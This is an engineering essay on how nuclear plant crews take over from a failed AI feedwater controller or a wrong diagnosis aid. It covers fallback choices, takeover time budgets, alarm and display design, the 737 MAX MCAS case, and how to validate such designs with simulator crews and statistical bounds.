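After an abrupt loss, such as a computer crash, the feedwater controller sends no more commands. Operators can easily recognise this failure unless the screen keeps displaying the last values. In *Ironies of Automation*, a much-cited paper on supervising automatic plant, Bainbridge (1983) wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". The panel should sound an alarm, remove the AI's values and show what is controlling the valve.

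Gradual degradation is harder to see because the controller compensates for it, as in the earlier example where nobody raised the pump speed. Bainbridge called this camouflage. The gap between the valve's actual and planned positions would also reveal a slowly clogging valve. The designers should decide beforehand how large a gap should trigger a takeover. The crew may have days to act, so it can use the planned transfer sequence.

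The AI may also take a wrong action, such as closing the valve when the level is already falling. One press gives the operator control of the valve, as in a planned transfer, but the AI must then stay locked out. If it could resume control by itself, the operator might open the valve and find it closing again a minute later.

When an AI aid gives wrong advice, the crew already controls the equipment but has to take over the diagnosis from the aid. Withdrawing the advice does not undo what the crew did because of it, such as isolating a healthy steam generator. The interface should list what the crew has done since the advice appeared, mark the actions they can reverse and give the procedure step to return to.

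### Choosing the fallback

Adelard describes systems that are safe whatever the AI does, for instance because a physical stop keeps a valve from opening too far. Such systems need no fallback, but the feedwater valve does, because a position within its limits can still be wrong. Something else has to control the level when the AI fails, and there are four candidates.

| Fallback | Suits | Fails or does harm when |
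|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | An AI failure with sound sensors and a working valve | It reads the same faulty sensor as the AI, or the valve has stuck |
| Frozen output, with the valve left where it is | An abrupt loss at steady power | The AI had just moved the valve to the wrong position, or steam flow is changing |
| Manual control | A slow failure, with a practised operator free to respond | The level moves too fast, or the operator is dealing with something more urgent |
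| Safe shutdown | A level that nothing else can hold | The crew assumes the problem is over, although the fuel still needs cooling |

Freezing the valve gives operators more time only if its position was about right. Suppose, for illustration, that the water level falls by half a percentage point a minute for every 1% that feedwater flow is below steam flow. With a 1% shortfall at steady power, the level takes 30 minutes to fall from 50% to 35%. If the flows match when the valve freezes but steam flow is rising by 0.5% a minute, the shortfall keeps growing and the level reaches 35% after about 11 minutes. If the AI had just mistakenly closed the valve far enough to cause a 10% shortfall, freezing the valve would maintain that shortfall and the level would reach 35% in 3 minutes.

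The conventional controller is the best choice in most cases, but it has to be independent of whatever caused the failure. If a level sensor sticks at a high reading, the AI closes the valve, and a conventional controller using the same sensor would close it too. Comparing readings from several level sensors before either controller uses them removes much of this risk.

A reactor trip greatly reduces the demand for feedwater but doesn't end it. The fallback is therefore a trip plus a separate supply of water to the steam generators, which the crew has to confirm.

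### Five minutes to save the level

The 10% shortfall can be used to estimate how long the operator has to act, using illustrative figures. The level starts at 50% and falls by 5 points a minute, and the protection system trips the reactor at 20%. To restore the level, the operator adds cold feedwater, which at first makes the indicated level shrink. If shrink can lower the reading by 5 points, opening the valve after the level has fallen below 25% may itself cause the trip. The operator therefore effectively has 5 minutes to open the valve, before the level falls below 25%.

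| | AI performance alarm | Plant's low-level alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | At 45%, after 1 minute | At 35%, after 3 minutes |
| Operator notices the alarm | 0.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| Operator works out what is wrong | 1.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Operator takes the valve and opens it | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Total | 4 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Result | 1 minute to spare | 1 minute too late |

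An operator who waits for the plant's own alarm cannot prevent the trip, however well the takeover goes. The general condition is that

(L − 25) / v ≥ t

where L is the level at which the alarm sounds, v is how fast the level falls in points a minute, and t is the response time in minutes. With a 3-minute response, the AI performance alarm is early enough for any fall slower than 6.7 points a minute, and the low-level alarm for any fall slower than 3.3.

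This advantage can easily be lost if the monitor checks only once a minute and waits for three detections in a row. It may then not sound its alarm until the level reaches 35%, no earlier than the plant's alarm.

Three minutes is also only a typical response time, and some crews will take longer. Suppose response times follow a lognormal distribution, with a median of 3 minutes and a standard deviation of 0.4 for the logarithm of the time. About two-thirds of crews would then take between 2 and 4.5 minutes, and a few would take much longer. The AI performance alarm leaves 4 minutes, which would be enough for 76% of crews, while the low-level alarm leaves 2 minutes, which would be enough for 16%. Even if an alarm sounded at the instant of failure, one crew in ten would respond too late.

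Based on these figures, the conventional controller should take over the valve automatically when the AI performance alarm sounds. The operator then has the much easier job of checking that the valve is opening and operating it manually if it isn't.

### When a person is the wrong fallback

According to Bainbridge, an operator can shut a process down by hand if it can safely be left for several minutes while someone works out what is happening. Failures that develop within a few seconds, as in her example of a pressurised water reactor, require a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the process. For slower failures that still leave less than several minutes, operators may be able to gain time with a response they have practised until it is automatic. This requires frequent training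 on a realistic simulator, and the designers need to be sure that they have covered every kind of failure.

Even when there is time, handing over to a person is wrong if that person has no more information than the AI. An operator who has only the stuck level reading will probably close the valve, just as the AI did. Handing over is also wrong if the event that disrupted the AI has given the crew something more urgent to do. A steam line break, for example, could push the feedwater controller outside its permitted conditions and also set off alarms throughout the control room.

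If the AI is used in a condition that neither the conventional controller nor a person can manage, the only fallback is a trip. Designers may still want to use it there, because that is where it seems to offer the most. An owner might accept this for feedwater control, where a trip is costly but safe. It would be hard to defend for any function that the plant still needs after shutdown.

### Why people who monitor take over badly

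Bainbridge's central argument was that automation leaves the operator with a job that only someone already in control can do well. Part of the reason is that manual skill, the sense of how much to adjust and when, fades without use. An experienced operator changes a process with a few well-timed actions and it moves smoothly to its new value, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a controller may have become a beginner again. Such an operator also has trouble interpreting the plant's response, because a swing might come from the fault or from the operator's own clumsy correction.

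Steam generator water level is particularly hard to control without recent practice. An operator who lacks it opens the feedwater valve, sees the level drop because of shrink, and opens the valve further. When the level recovers, it overshoots, and the operator closes the valve too much.

Operators who control a process by hand keep a mental picture of it, including what they have just done and what they expect next. Bainbridge noted that they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the plant. An operator who has to take over within 3 minutes has no time for this and acts on very little information.

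Telling operators to watch more closely will not help much. Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Requiring operators to log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. For a feedwater valve at full power, the simulator is the better choice, since a mistake during hands-on practice could trip the plant. The better the AI is, the more of this training the crew needs, because they get less practice from real failures.

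Endsley (2023) extended the argument to AI in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*. Her *automation conundrum* is that the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. She argues that AI makes this worse because it works well in more situations and nobody can read its rules. Operators have to guess its limits from experience, and those limits change if it keeps learning.

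Her last point applies less to a nuclear plant. Adelard considers AI that keeps learning in service too hard to justify for most uses, so a plant's AI would probably change only when engineers update it. A more troubling problem is that operators may not realise when they have lost track of a situation. People who do realise it usually become cautious and look for more information, but Endsley reports that a meta-analysis of 37 studies found a very poor correlation between how aware people thought they were and how aware they actually were. A display that relies on operators to ask for details when unsure may therefore go unused when they most need it.

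### Do the experiments bear this out?

Many studies have examined what happens when automation fails, though few involved nuclear operators. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 studies that had varied how much of a task was automated. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) summarise the result in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while it functioned, but they were less aware of the situation and performed worse when it failed. The researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. They acknowledge that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces.

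An experiment at Idaho National Laboratory shows the size of the trade-off in a simple task. In *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015), 16 laboratory employees ran a simulated chemical plant with seven levels, temperatures and concentrations to control. Only four had experience as process operators. Each trained for a day, then worked with four degrees of automation over four sessions. Every 20-minute run included two customer changes and two faults, such as a pump that slowly lost flow without any message.

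| Who controlled the process | Time out of range in the minute after a customer change took effect | Time out of range in the minute after a fault | Safety shutdowns per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 8.0 seconds | 5.8 seconds | 0.06 |
| Automation proposed actions and the participant approved them | 6.7 seconds | 7.0 seconds | 0.06 |
| Participant chose which tasks to automate | 2.2 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 0.11 |
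| Automation | 1.0 second | 16.7 seconds | 0.13 |

After each fault, the process spent 11 seconds longer out of range under full automation than under manual control, nearly three times as long. But in the three minutes around each customer change, full automation reduced the time out of range by 19 seconds. A designer who looked only at the average would choose full automation and accept twice as many shutdowns after faults.

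Letting participants choose what to automate did not protect them when it failed, although they rated that arrangement as the least complex. Practice helped more. The average time out of range after a fault fell from 15.1 seconds in the first session to 8.1 in the fourth, even though everyone had already passed a competence test. The participants met a fault about every ten minutes, so they were expecting trouble, whereas an operator whose AI has worked for a year would not be.

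Studies in nuclear simulators have mostly not found the expected decline in performance when automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalysed four of them, three from the Halden Reactor Project and one from the French utility EDF. In a 2009 Halden experiment, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power, and operators who were not used to automation running the whole plant helped it when something failed. The researchers searched the performance data, videos and interviews for moments when a crew had lost track of events. They identified 17 probable cases for experts to examine, and concluded that the expected decline was absent. In EDF's 2002 experiment, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no measurable effect on how people handled failures, but the participants were mostly engineers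 and worked alone.

The most direct challenge to the lumberjack effect is *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. As the degree of automation rose, their awareness of the situation improved and they handled failures no worse.

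Wickens and colleagues object that the failure tested was a valve in the simulated plant that did not close, while the software that helped the crew with procedures kept working. Help with procedures could well make a stuck valve easier to deal with, but this would not show how crews would cope if the software gave them a wrong step. Wickens and colleagues also point out that the researchers did not measure routine performance, and that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The measure of awareness recorded whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values.

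The objection about what failed seems decisive for takeovers. Wickens and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that the operators' own ratings, which did fit the lumberjack effect, deserved more weight. If people judge their own awareness as poorly as Endsley reports, those ratings are weak evidence for either side.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, compared degrees of automation in a simulated steam generator task. High automation and automation that acts with the operator's consent gave the best overall results. The published summary does not mention any automation failures, so the study supports using these kinds of automation for routine control but provides little evidence about what happens after a failure.

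Operators sometimes rescue a plant when its automation fails. Lackman and Söderlund surveyed such events for the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority in *Situations Saved by the Human Operator when Automation Failed*. The survey cannot give a success rate because it leaves out failed attempts, but it shows why designers should keep manual control available even where the conventional controller takes over first.

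No one has established how well a licensed crew would take over from a failed AI. It is better to assume that the crew would do it poorly. If that assumption is wrong, the plant has an automatic fallback it did not need, but wrongly assuming a good takeover could lead to a reactor trip or something worse.

### What the 737 MAX pilots could not see

The two fatal Boeing 737 MAX accidents show how an interface can make taking control almost impossible. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) examined the accidents for lessons about nuclear plants in their report for Idaho National Laboratory, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*.

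The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher on the wing, which made it easier to climb too steeply and risk a stall. Boeing added software called MCAS to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors. When a sensor indicated too steep an angle during manual flight, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down. In both accidents a faulty sensor gave a false angle, so MCAS pushed the nose down when it should not have.

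The pilots could have countered this by adjusting the tail by hand, but they could not tell from anything in the cockpit that MCAS was acting, or why. Skraaning and colleagues describe them as battling a hidden system. Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight crew's manual and the training for pilots moving to the new model.

Boeing once considered a light to warn of an MCAS failure, but later combined it with the failure light for another system. Even a separate light might have stayed dark if it depended on MCAS detecting its own failure, because the software was responding as designed to a false reading. The pilots needed to see that MCAS was moving the tail and which reading had caused it. For the feedwater controller, the equivalent is a line such as "AI closing valve: level sensor B reads 68%". An operator who can see that the other sensors read 45% would know at once what was wrong.

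The case also matters to regulators. Boeing's meeting minutes included a warning that if the company emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". A supplier could likewise present a neural network as an improved version of the old feedwater controller. Whatever the supplier calls it, a reviewer should ask how the network can fail in ways that the old controller could not.

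Skraaning and colleagues accept that some automation can stay hidden from operators. Electronic stability control in cars works silently and has saved many lives, and displaying every automatic action could overload a control room crew. They suggest that even MCAS might have been safe in the background if it had required several sensors to agree. Hiding automation is reasonable when its failure can never require a person to act, but a failure of the feedwater controller can require operators to step in.

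### What the takeover display should contain

The best nuclear evidence for showing operators what automation is doing comes from three full-scope simulator experiments with licensed crews. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) report that crews performed better in the first two when displays showed the activity of individual controllers, interlocks and protection functions. They found no such benefit in the third, where the automation carried out procedures and had its own dedicated displays. Both the automation and the style of display had changed, so it is unclear which was responsible. The feedwater controller resembles the automation in the first two experiments, so there is a fair case for displaying its actions, but a weaker one for displaying those of software that carries out procedures.

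More information does not reliably help. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of a widely used US military model of what an automated agent should disclose about itself, and found its effects on performance, workload and awareness too inconsistent to accept the model as validated. A takeover display should therefore show only what the operator needs in the next few minutes, and should be the same every time. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that greater transparency helped people use automation more accurately, but that letting them choose the level was no better than a fixed setting.

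The display below continues the time budget. The plant is at 80% power and the conventional controller is unavailable. The AI closed the valve slightly at 14:20, and the alarm sounded a minute later, when the level was 45%.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| What failed | "14:21 AI FEEDWATER CONTROL UNRELIABLE. Level falling and AI is not opening valve" |
| What the AI last did | "14:20 AI closed valve from 60% to 54%" |
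| What is still automatic | "Pump speed: AUTOMATIC. Reactor trip: AUTOMATIC. Conventional valve control: NOT AVAILABLE" |
| Time remaining | "4 minutes to open valve, at present rate" |
| First action | "Take valve and open to at least 60%. Level may dip before it rises" |

The display gives the valve's position before and after the move because an operator could easily overlook a change of only 6 points. It includes a note about the dip because an operator who did not expect shrink might close the valve again. The recommended opening comes from the planned position for this power, not from the AI.

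The time remaining should also come from the level sensors and a simple calculation outside the AI's software. During swell, the calculation would overestimate the time remaining, so the display should show "time unknown" if the level trend and the water balance disagree.

If the conventional controller takes over the valve automatically, the first action becomes "Check that valve is opening towards 60%". The line stating what is still automatic may be the most valuable, because an operator who thinks everything has failed may take over pumps that were working properly.

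For the diagnosis aid, a line such as "Next irreversible step: isolate steam generator B. Confirm event first" is more useful than a clock.

### Giving control back to the AI

Once the level is steady, someone will want to switch the AI back on. Whether that is safe depends mainly on why it failed. The times and margins here are illustrative.

| Why the operator took over | When the AI may have control again |
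|---|---|
| The AI's computer lost power | After a restart, 10 minutes of steady level and a background check |
| A sensor failed | After a technician has repaired and tested the sensor, then a background check |
| The plant left the AI's permitted conditions | After 10 minutes back inside them, then a background check |
| The AI gave a wrong command and nobody knows why | Not until engineers have found the cause |
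| Engineers retrained or changed the AI | After they have repeated its tests |

In the background check, the AI calculates a valve position without controlling the valve, and the panel compares it with the actual position. If the two stay within, say, 5 points of each other, the operator can return control to the AI using the same steps as in a planned transfer. After a second unexplained failure in the same month, the AI should stay off until engineers have reviewed both failures.

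A successful background check provides little evidence about rare failures. If an AI has controlled n power changes without a fault, the chance of a fault in the next one could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, or 10% after 30 changes. If an AI fails during a power change and then matches the operator for half an hour at steady power, it has not been tested again in the conditions where it failed. Engineers can replay the recorded sensor readings from the failure to see whether the AI makes the same mistake, but a replay can't show how the plant would have responded to a different command.

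Retraining an AI calls for more caution than repairing conventional software. Adelard points out that engineers can usually show that a repair has not introduced faults elsewhere, but that a change to an AI's training data may alter its behaviour in apparently unrelated ways. A feedwater controller retrained to handle a slow valve might become worse at handling swell, so engineers have to repeat all the tests, not just the one for the slow valve.

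The crew also has to be willing to use the AI again after it fails. Evidence on this is thin because the nuclear experiments in this section measured how crews handled failures, not how their trust recovered afterwards. Adelard warns that people may lose confidence in an AI if they see it fail early on at something they consider simple. In the tests of the military model, more disclosure sometimes clearly improved trust and sometimes showed an effect in only part of the data.

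Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Managers can pressure operators into switching an AI on, but a specific account of the failure might give them a reason to rely on it. From a message such as "Level sensor B read high. Replaced and tested at 16:40", operators can see that someone found and fixed the problem. If the panel can show only "AI restored", it is reasonable for operators to stay ready to take manual control.

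## Testing the displays, alarms and transfers with crews

The designs for the diagnosis aid and the feedwater controller depend on guesses about operators, for instance that a crew will check the steam-line radiation before isolating a steam generator. Designers have to watch crews use the interface to find out whether these guesses are right. Time on a full simulator is scarce, so they should first test what they can without one.

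### From task list to simulator

Designers start with a *task analysis*, which lists what the operator has to notice, decide and do, and how long each step can take. For a takeover of the feedwater valve, each line of the takeover display should meet a need on this list. NUREG-0711, the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012), counts a display that no task needs as a discrepancy because it adds clutter.

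In a *walk-through*, operators talk through a disturbance using pictures of the screens. This takes an afternoon and can reveal misunderstandings that the designers would miss. For example, an AI engineer would understand the message "Readings unlike training data", but an operator might think it refers to crew training, which is what "training" usually means in a plant.

A *part-task experiment* isolates one piece of the operator's job. For example, thirty operators could each judge 20 diagnosis screens, some showing wrong diagnoses, without running a simulated plant. Full-simulator validation follows once the design is complete, and monitoring begins when the plant starts using the system.

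The NRC treats early tests as a way to explore design choices, and validation as a test of whether the final design meets its requirements. Idaho National Laboratory describes how to evaluate control room upgrades throughout the design process. *Measurement sufficiency versus completeness*, a conference paper on such upgrades, argues that repeated early evaluations can form the basis of a safety case for a new interface. This approach is attractive for AI because few crews are available for the final test. However, an early result may not hold after engineers retrain the diagnosis aid, because the new version will make different mistakes, which crews may not catch.

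*Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, by Boring, Spielman and colleagues, sets out methods for testing language-model software and its users at each stage from design to monitoring.

### What the NRC asks of validation

*Integrated system validation* tests the equipment, software, procedures and people together. A workshop paper published by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2021) reports that five experts ranked it first among 11 topics on which the NRC might write new guidance.

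The NRC expects the testers to have had no part in the design. The simulator should reproduce the whole interface, including displays that the scenarios do not use and any delays in the data. The participants should be licensed operators, not instructors or engineers. The testers should not choose crews because they perform well, or reuse people from earlier evaluations. Participants should train until their performance stops improving, but not on the test scenarios.

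The applicant sets a criterion for each measure in advance and states whether it is pass/fail or only helps explain the results. If a design misses a pass/fail criterion, the applicant has to resolve the problem before the design is accepted.

The NRC's list of situations to sample includes failed automation, taking manual control from an automatic system and sudden jumps in workload. The NRC warns against relying too much on textbook accidents or on scenarios that everyone expects to go well. One of its examples is a tube rupture in which the radiation monitors on the steam side have failed. Without this main sign of the rupture, the crew has to reason from slight changes in pressure and level. This would be a hard test for the diagnosis aid's screen, which displays an instruction to check the instrument that has failed.

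An owner may not need validation for a modification that barely changes what operators do. A supplier would have a weak case for skipping validation of the feedwater controller on these grounds. The controller replaces another automatic controller, but it also gives operators a new alarm, a new takeover display and a new kind of failure to recognise.

New reactor designs may get a narrower review than the one in NUREG-0711, which the NRC wrote for large light-water reactors. Under the agency's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026), reviewers concentrate on the parts of each design that matter most to safety and are likely to challenge its operators.

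### Five scenarios and three interfaces

The following scenarios would test the two invented AI components. All details are illustrative.

| Scenario | What happens | What the crew should do |
|---|---|---|
| Correct AI | A tube ruptures. The aid lists tube rupture and small coolant leak, and steam-line radiation rises after 3 minutes | Check the radiation and open the tube rupture procedure without delay |
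| Confidently wrong AI | An unfamiliar leak occurs. The aid lists only tube rupture, and steam-line radiation stays flat | Return to the diagnostic steps before isolating a steam generator |
| False AI alarm | The feedwater controller handles swell correctly, but its performance alarm sounds | Check the level and flows, and keep the level steady whether or not they take the valve |
| Missed failure | The controller slowly closes the valve within its permitted range, and no AI alarm sounds | Notice the falling level and take the valve |
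| AI failure during a disturbance | A feedwater pump stops, plant alarms sound and the controller freezes. The conventional controller is unavailable | Respond to the pump failure and assign one operator to the valve |

Crews should run each scenario with one of three interfaces: the full design, one with the same AI but no uncertainty display or performance alarm, or one without AI. Comparing the two versions with AI shows whether the additions help. Comparing either of them with the interface without AI shows whether the plant is better off having the AI.

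The failure that the alarm misses may produce the most awkward result. Crews with a performance alarm may watch the level less closely because they expect the alarm to warn them. If they notice this failure later than crews without the alarm, the designers have to weigh that delay against the failures the alarm catches.

The crews without AI need an equally hard problem. In the missed-failure scenario, the conventional controller should close the valve in the same way. Otherwise the comparison will favour the interface without AI simply because its crews had no failure to handle.

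A crew would recognise the same leak if it came up three times, so each crew should run each scenario once and use a different interface for each. The NRC advises against assigning scenarios at random, since random assignment balances the groups only when there are many crews. The researchers should arrange the assignments so that every crew gets a similar range of scenarios and the easy scenario does not always come first. With nine crews, three would run each combination of scenario and interface.

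If the researchers invent the aid's wrong diagnosis, crews may reject it as implausible. Running the real aid may give different crews different answers. A good compromise is to replay a mistake that the aid made in the engineers' own tests.

The AI or its alarm goes wrong in four of the five scenarios, so crews will soon expect trouble. The researchers would have to add dozens of uneventful runs to match an AI that is right nine times in ten. A more practical approach is to let crews use a working AI through several days of training, then report the results of each crew's first AI failure separately, since that failure is the closest to a real surprise.

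### What to measure

| Measure | Definition | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of correct advice | Share of correct diagnoses that the crew acts on | Pass/fail |
| Acceptance of incorrect advice | Share of wrong diagnoses that the crew acts on | Pass/fail |
| Detection time | Time from the first visible sign of an AI failure to the crew's first remark or action about it | Pass/fail |
| Takeover success | The operator opens the valve far enough before the level falls below 25% | Pass/fail |
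| Plant outcome | Reactor trips, lowest water level, healthy steam generators isolated | Pass/fail |
| Workload | Operators' ratings after the run, and routine tasks they missed during it | Explains results |
| Situation awareness | Answers to questions about the plant and the AI | Explains results |

A crew that acts on the AI's correct diagnosis might have reached it alone. If crews open the right procedure in 80% of runs without AI and 90% with a correct aid, the aid adds 10 percentage points. Suppose that, for the unfamiliar leak, 20% of crews without AI wrongly open the tube rupture procedure, compared with 60% of crews who see only the AI's answer, "tube rupture", and 30% of those who see the full display. The full display then prevents 30 of the 40 percentage points of error that the wrong answer adds, but crews using it still do worse than crews without AI.

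If the aid is right nine times in ten, these illustrative figures give an average gain of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10, or 8 points. The aid would still be harmful overall if each extra wrong procedure caused more than nine times the harm that each extra right one prevented. A reviewer therefore needs both acceptance rates as well as the average.

Average detection times can be misleading when some crews never notice the failure. If eight crews notice after an average of 2 minutes and two never do, reporting only the average leaves out the most important result, which is that two crews missed the failure. The share of crews that notice in time is a better measure. Pressing the takeover button should not count as success by itself, because the operator may then open a valve too little or too late.

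Researchers can measure operators' awareness with SAGAT, a method in which they pause the simulator, hide the screens and ask the operators what the plant is doing. If the plant has an AI component, the questions should include which functions it controls and what it did last. The pause should come after the decision the researchers want to study, because a question about steam-line radiation, for example, may prompt the crew to check it.

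### Trust ratings and actual reliance

Asking operators whether they trust the AI is much easier than recording what they do with it. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) found only 13 suitable user studies among 481 search results. These studies most often used subjective measures such as perceptions, trust and attitudes. None of the 13 systems had yet been proven in operation.

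*Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), a review from Idaho National Laboratory, treats trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property of the system. Reliance is what the operator does, and the three can differ. Operators may follow a diagnosis aid they distrust because there is no time to check it, or check one they trust because the procedure requires it.

The review covers 41 papers and groups the influences on trust under the system's trustworthiness, its performance, the operator's skill and perceived risk. In some studies, higher risk made people rely more on automation, while in others it reduced their trust in it and their use of it. A questionnaire rating given after a simulated accident may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour in a real one. Yamani and colleagues had experiments under way on colour-coded confidence and on differences between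 students and laboratory employees, but their paper reports no reliance data.

Suppose two crews both rate their trust in the aid at 5 out of 7. Both accept 95% of its correct answers, but the first crew also accepts 90% of its wrong answers, while the second accepts only 20%. The second crew is much better at telling good advice from bad, but the trust ratings don't reflect this. Researchers can see the difference in the simulator's records, which show whether someone opened the radiation trend before starting the procedure. Trust ratings can help explain why a crew rejected good advice, but they should not decide whether the design passes.

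### A model for estimating awareness

Pausing a simulator to measure operators' awareness disrupts their work, so researchers would like to estimate it without pausing. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model for this. Experts rated 11 influences, such as training and task complexity, in 212 event reports from Chinese plants. A probability network combines these influences with stress, estimated from skin conductance, and attention, estimated from pupil size. A separate neural network predicts how operators will rate their own awareness.

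The test used one tube rupture scenario lasting about 25 minutes, with 41 participants, of whom 33 were licensed operators. At four points in the scenario, the network's estimates were within 2 percentage points of the SAGAT scores, but the estimates ranged only from 0.762 to 0.776 and the scores from 0.778 to 0.791. A constant guess of 0.78 would have been closer at all four points. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the model would recognise a crew that had lost track of events. The paper also lists SAGAT scores at four points but describes only two pauses.

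Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between the network's estimates and the operators' own ratings (p = 0.385), and concluded that the two were statistically equivalent. That conclusion does not follow, because a comparison of 14 values can easily miss a real difference. Another weakness is that the network learns how aware operators think they are, which Endsley reported to be a very poor guide to how aware they actually are.

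The researchers acknowledge that their data were limited and that the neural network may have overfitted, but they suggest using the model to warn of declining awareness in real time. This use is still a research proposal, and a reviewer should not accept the model's output in place of a crew test. The published experiment did not involve an AI aid.

### Ten successes out of ten

Suppose ten crews face a failure of the feedwater controller and all ten take over successfully. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

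p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Crews tested, all successful | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

So after a perfect result with ten crews, one takeover in four might still fail. Showing that the failure rate is below 5% takes 59 crews with no failures, or 93 with one. Even a design with a true failure rate of 1% has a 45% chance of at least one failure among 59 crews.

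A control room typically has five or six crews, so no plant can supply 59. Repeating the test with the same crews adds less information than the number of runs suggests, because a crew that does well once will probably do well again. If ten crews each do six takeovers and the correlation between a crew's runs is 0.3 (illustrative), the 60 runs are equivalent to about 60 / (1 + 5 × 0.3), or 24, independent runs, and the bound is about 12%. The crews will also expect a failure after the first run.

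Comparisons between interfaces have the same problem. If nine of ten crews succeed with the full display and six of ten without it, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 30% of the time.

The NRC sets no minimum number of crews in its validation criteria. It asks applicants to document the "statistical and logical bases" for their conclusion and to allow a margin of error, because real performance may vary more than test performance. The NRC's earlier methods report, *Integrated System Validation*, treats statistics as only part of the case, along with how well the test represents the system and its performance. Papers collected by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency discuss whether inferential statistics are meaningful in control room validation at all, and what might replace them.

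They are meaningful here, if only because no one can present ten successes as proof of reliability when the bound is reported with them. But the rest of the case must come from other evidence.

### Getting more from a few crews

Response times contain more information than a count of successes. In the earlier time budget, the AI performance alarm left crews 4 minutes to open the valve. Ten crews that all take nearly 4 minutes have the same success rate as ten that all take about 2, but the second group has a much larger margin.

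If response times follow a lognormal distribution, ten crews can be enough to show a failure rate below 5% with 95% confidence, provided their average log time is at least 2.91 standard deviations below the logarithm of the limit. For a 4-minute limit and a standard deviation of 0.25 in log time, the typical time must be at most 4 × exp(−2.91 × 0.25), or about 1.9 minutes. The lognormal assumption is the weak point, because a crew that never notices the alarm does not fit the same distribution as nine crews that respond promptly, and ten crews are too few to show how often this happens.

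Part-task studies can use more participants to answer narrow questions. In research published as RIL 2022-11, the NRC ran three large experiments in which novices performed common control room tasks, then tested the findings with formerly licensed operators on a full-scope simulator. Designers could test the diagnosis screen in the same order, comparing several wordings of "Check next" with a large group and then trying the best one with a few licensed crews in a realistic disturbance. The simulator test should concentrate on whether crews read the line while alarms are sounding, because the large study would not show this.

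A conservative fallback reduces the evidence needed from crew tests. Suppose the plant can accept losing control of the water level in no more than 1% of AI failures. Without a fallback, demonstrating this would take 299 successful crews. If the conventional controller takes over automatically and fails only 2% of the time, a crew failure rate of 26% gives a combined rate of 0.02 × 0.26, or about 0.5%. Engineers can test the controller in hundreds of simulated runs without a crew, so the evidence is much easier to gather.

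The multiplication is valid only if crews do no worse when the controller also fails, for example because a level sensor is stuck. The crew test should therefore start with the fallback unavailable, and some runs should include the fault that disabled it.

### Acceptance questions for a reviewer

A reviewer deciding whether to accept the interface could ask:

- Which decision does each uncertainty display or AI performance alarm change, and did crews in the test make that decision better?
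- When the AI was wrong, did crews with the full interface do at least as well as crews without AI? If not, what justifies the extra errors?
- Did the wrong answers include real mistakes by this AI, with all the equipment working?
- How did each crew handle its first AI failure, before it had reason to expect one?
- What is the upper bound on the takeover failure rate, and which fallback covers the remaining risk?
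- Can that fallback fail for the same reason as the AI?
- Does the plant have the same software version that the crews tested? If engineers have retrained the AI since, which crew tests did they repeat?
- Who can order the AI switched off after installation, and on what evidence?

### Signs of failure after installation

The NRC expects a monitoring programme that starts when the first fuel goes into the reactor, tracks trends in human performance and detects any decline before it compromises safety. The programme does not have to repeat the full validation. Where a plant cannot measure performance in real accidents, it should use the closest available information, such as results from simulator training.

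Crews already train on simulators regularly, so the plant could include one wrong AI answer or failed controller in each crew's training every year. With six crews, this would add 30 runs in five years. Because the same crews would repeat the test, these runs would provide less evidence than 30 independent tests, but they would show whether performance is getting worse.

| Sign | Possible cause | First response |
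|---|---|---|
| Operators silence the AI performance alarm and take no action | Most alarms are false, or the required action is unclear | Count how many were real, then change the threshold or the message |
| Crews check the steam-line radiation less often before following the aid | They have come to depend on it | Give them a confidently wrong answer in the next simulator session |
| Operators leave the AI off when they could use it | They distrust it, perhaps rightly | Ask them why and review its recent outputs |
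| Takeovers in training become slower | Manual skill is fading | Schedule more practice with the valve |
| AI performance alarms stop altogether | The AI has improved, or the monitor has stopped working | Feed the monitor an input that should trigger it |
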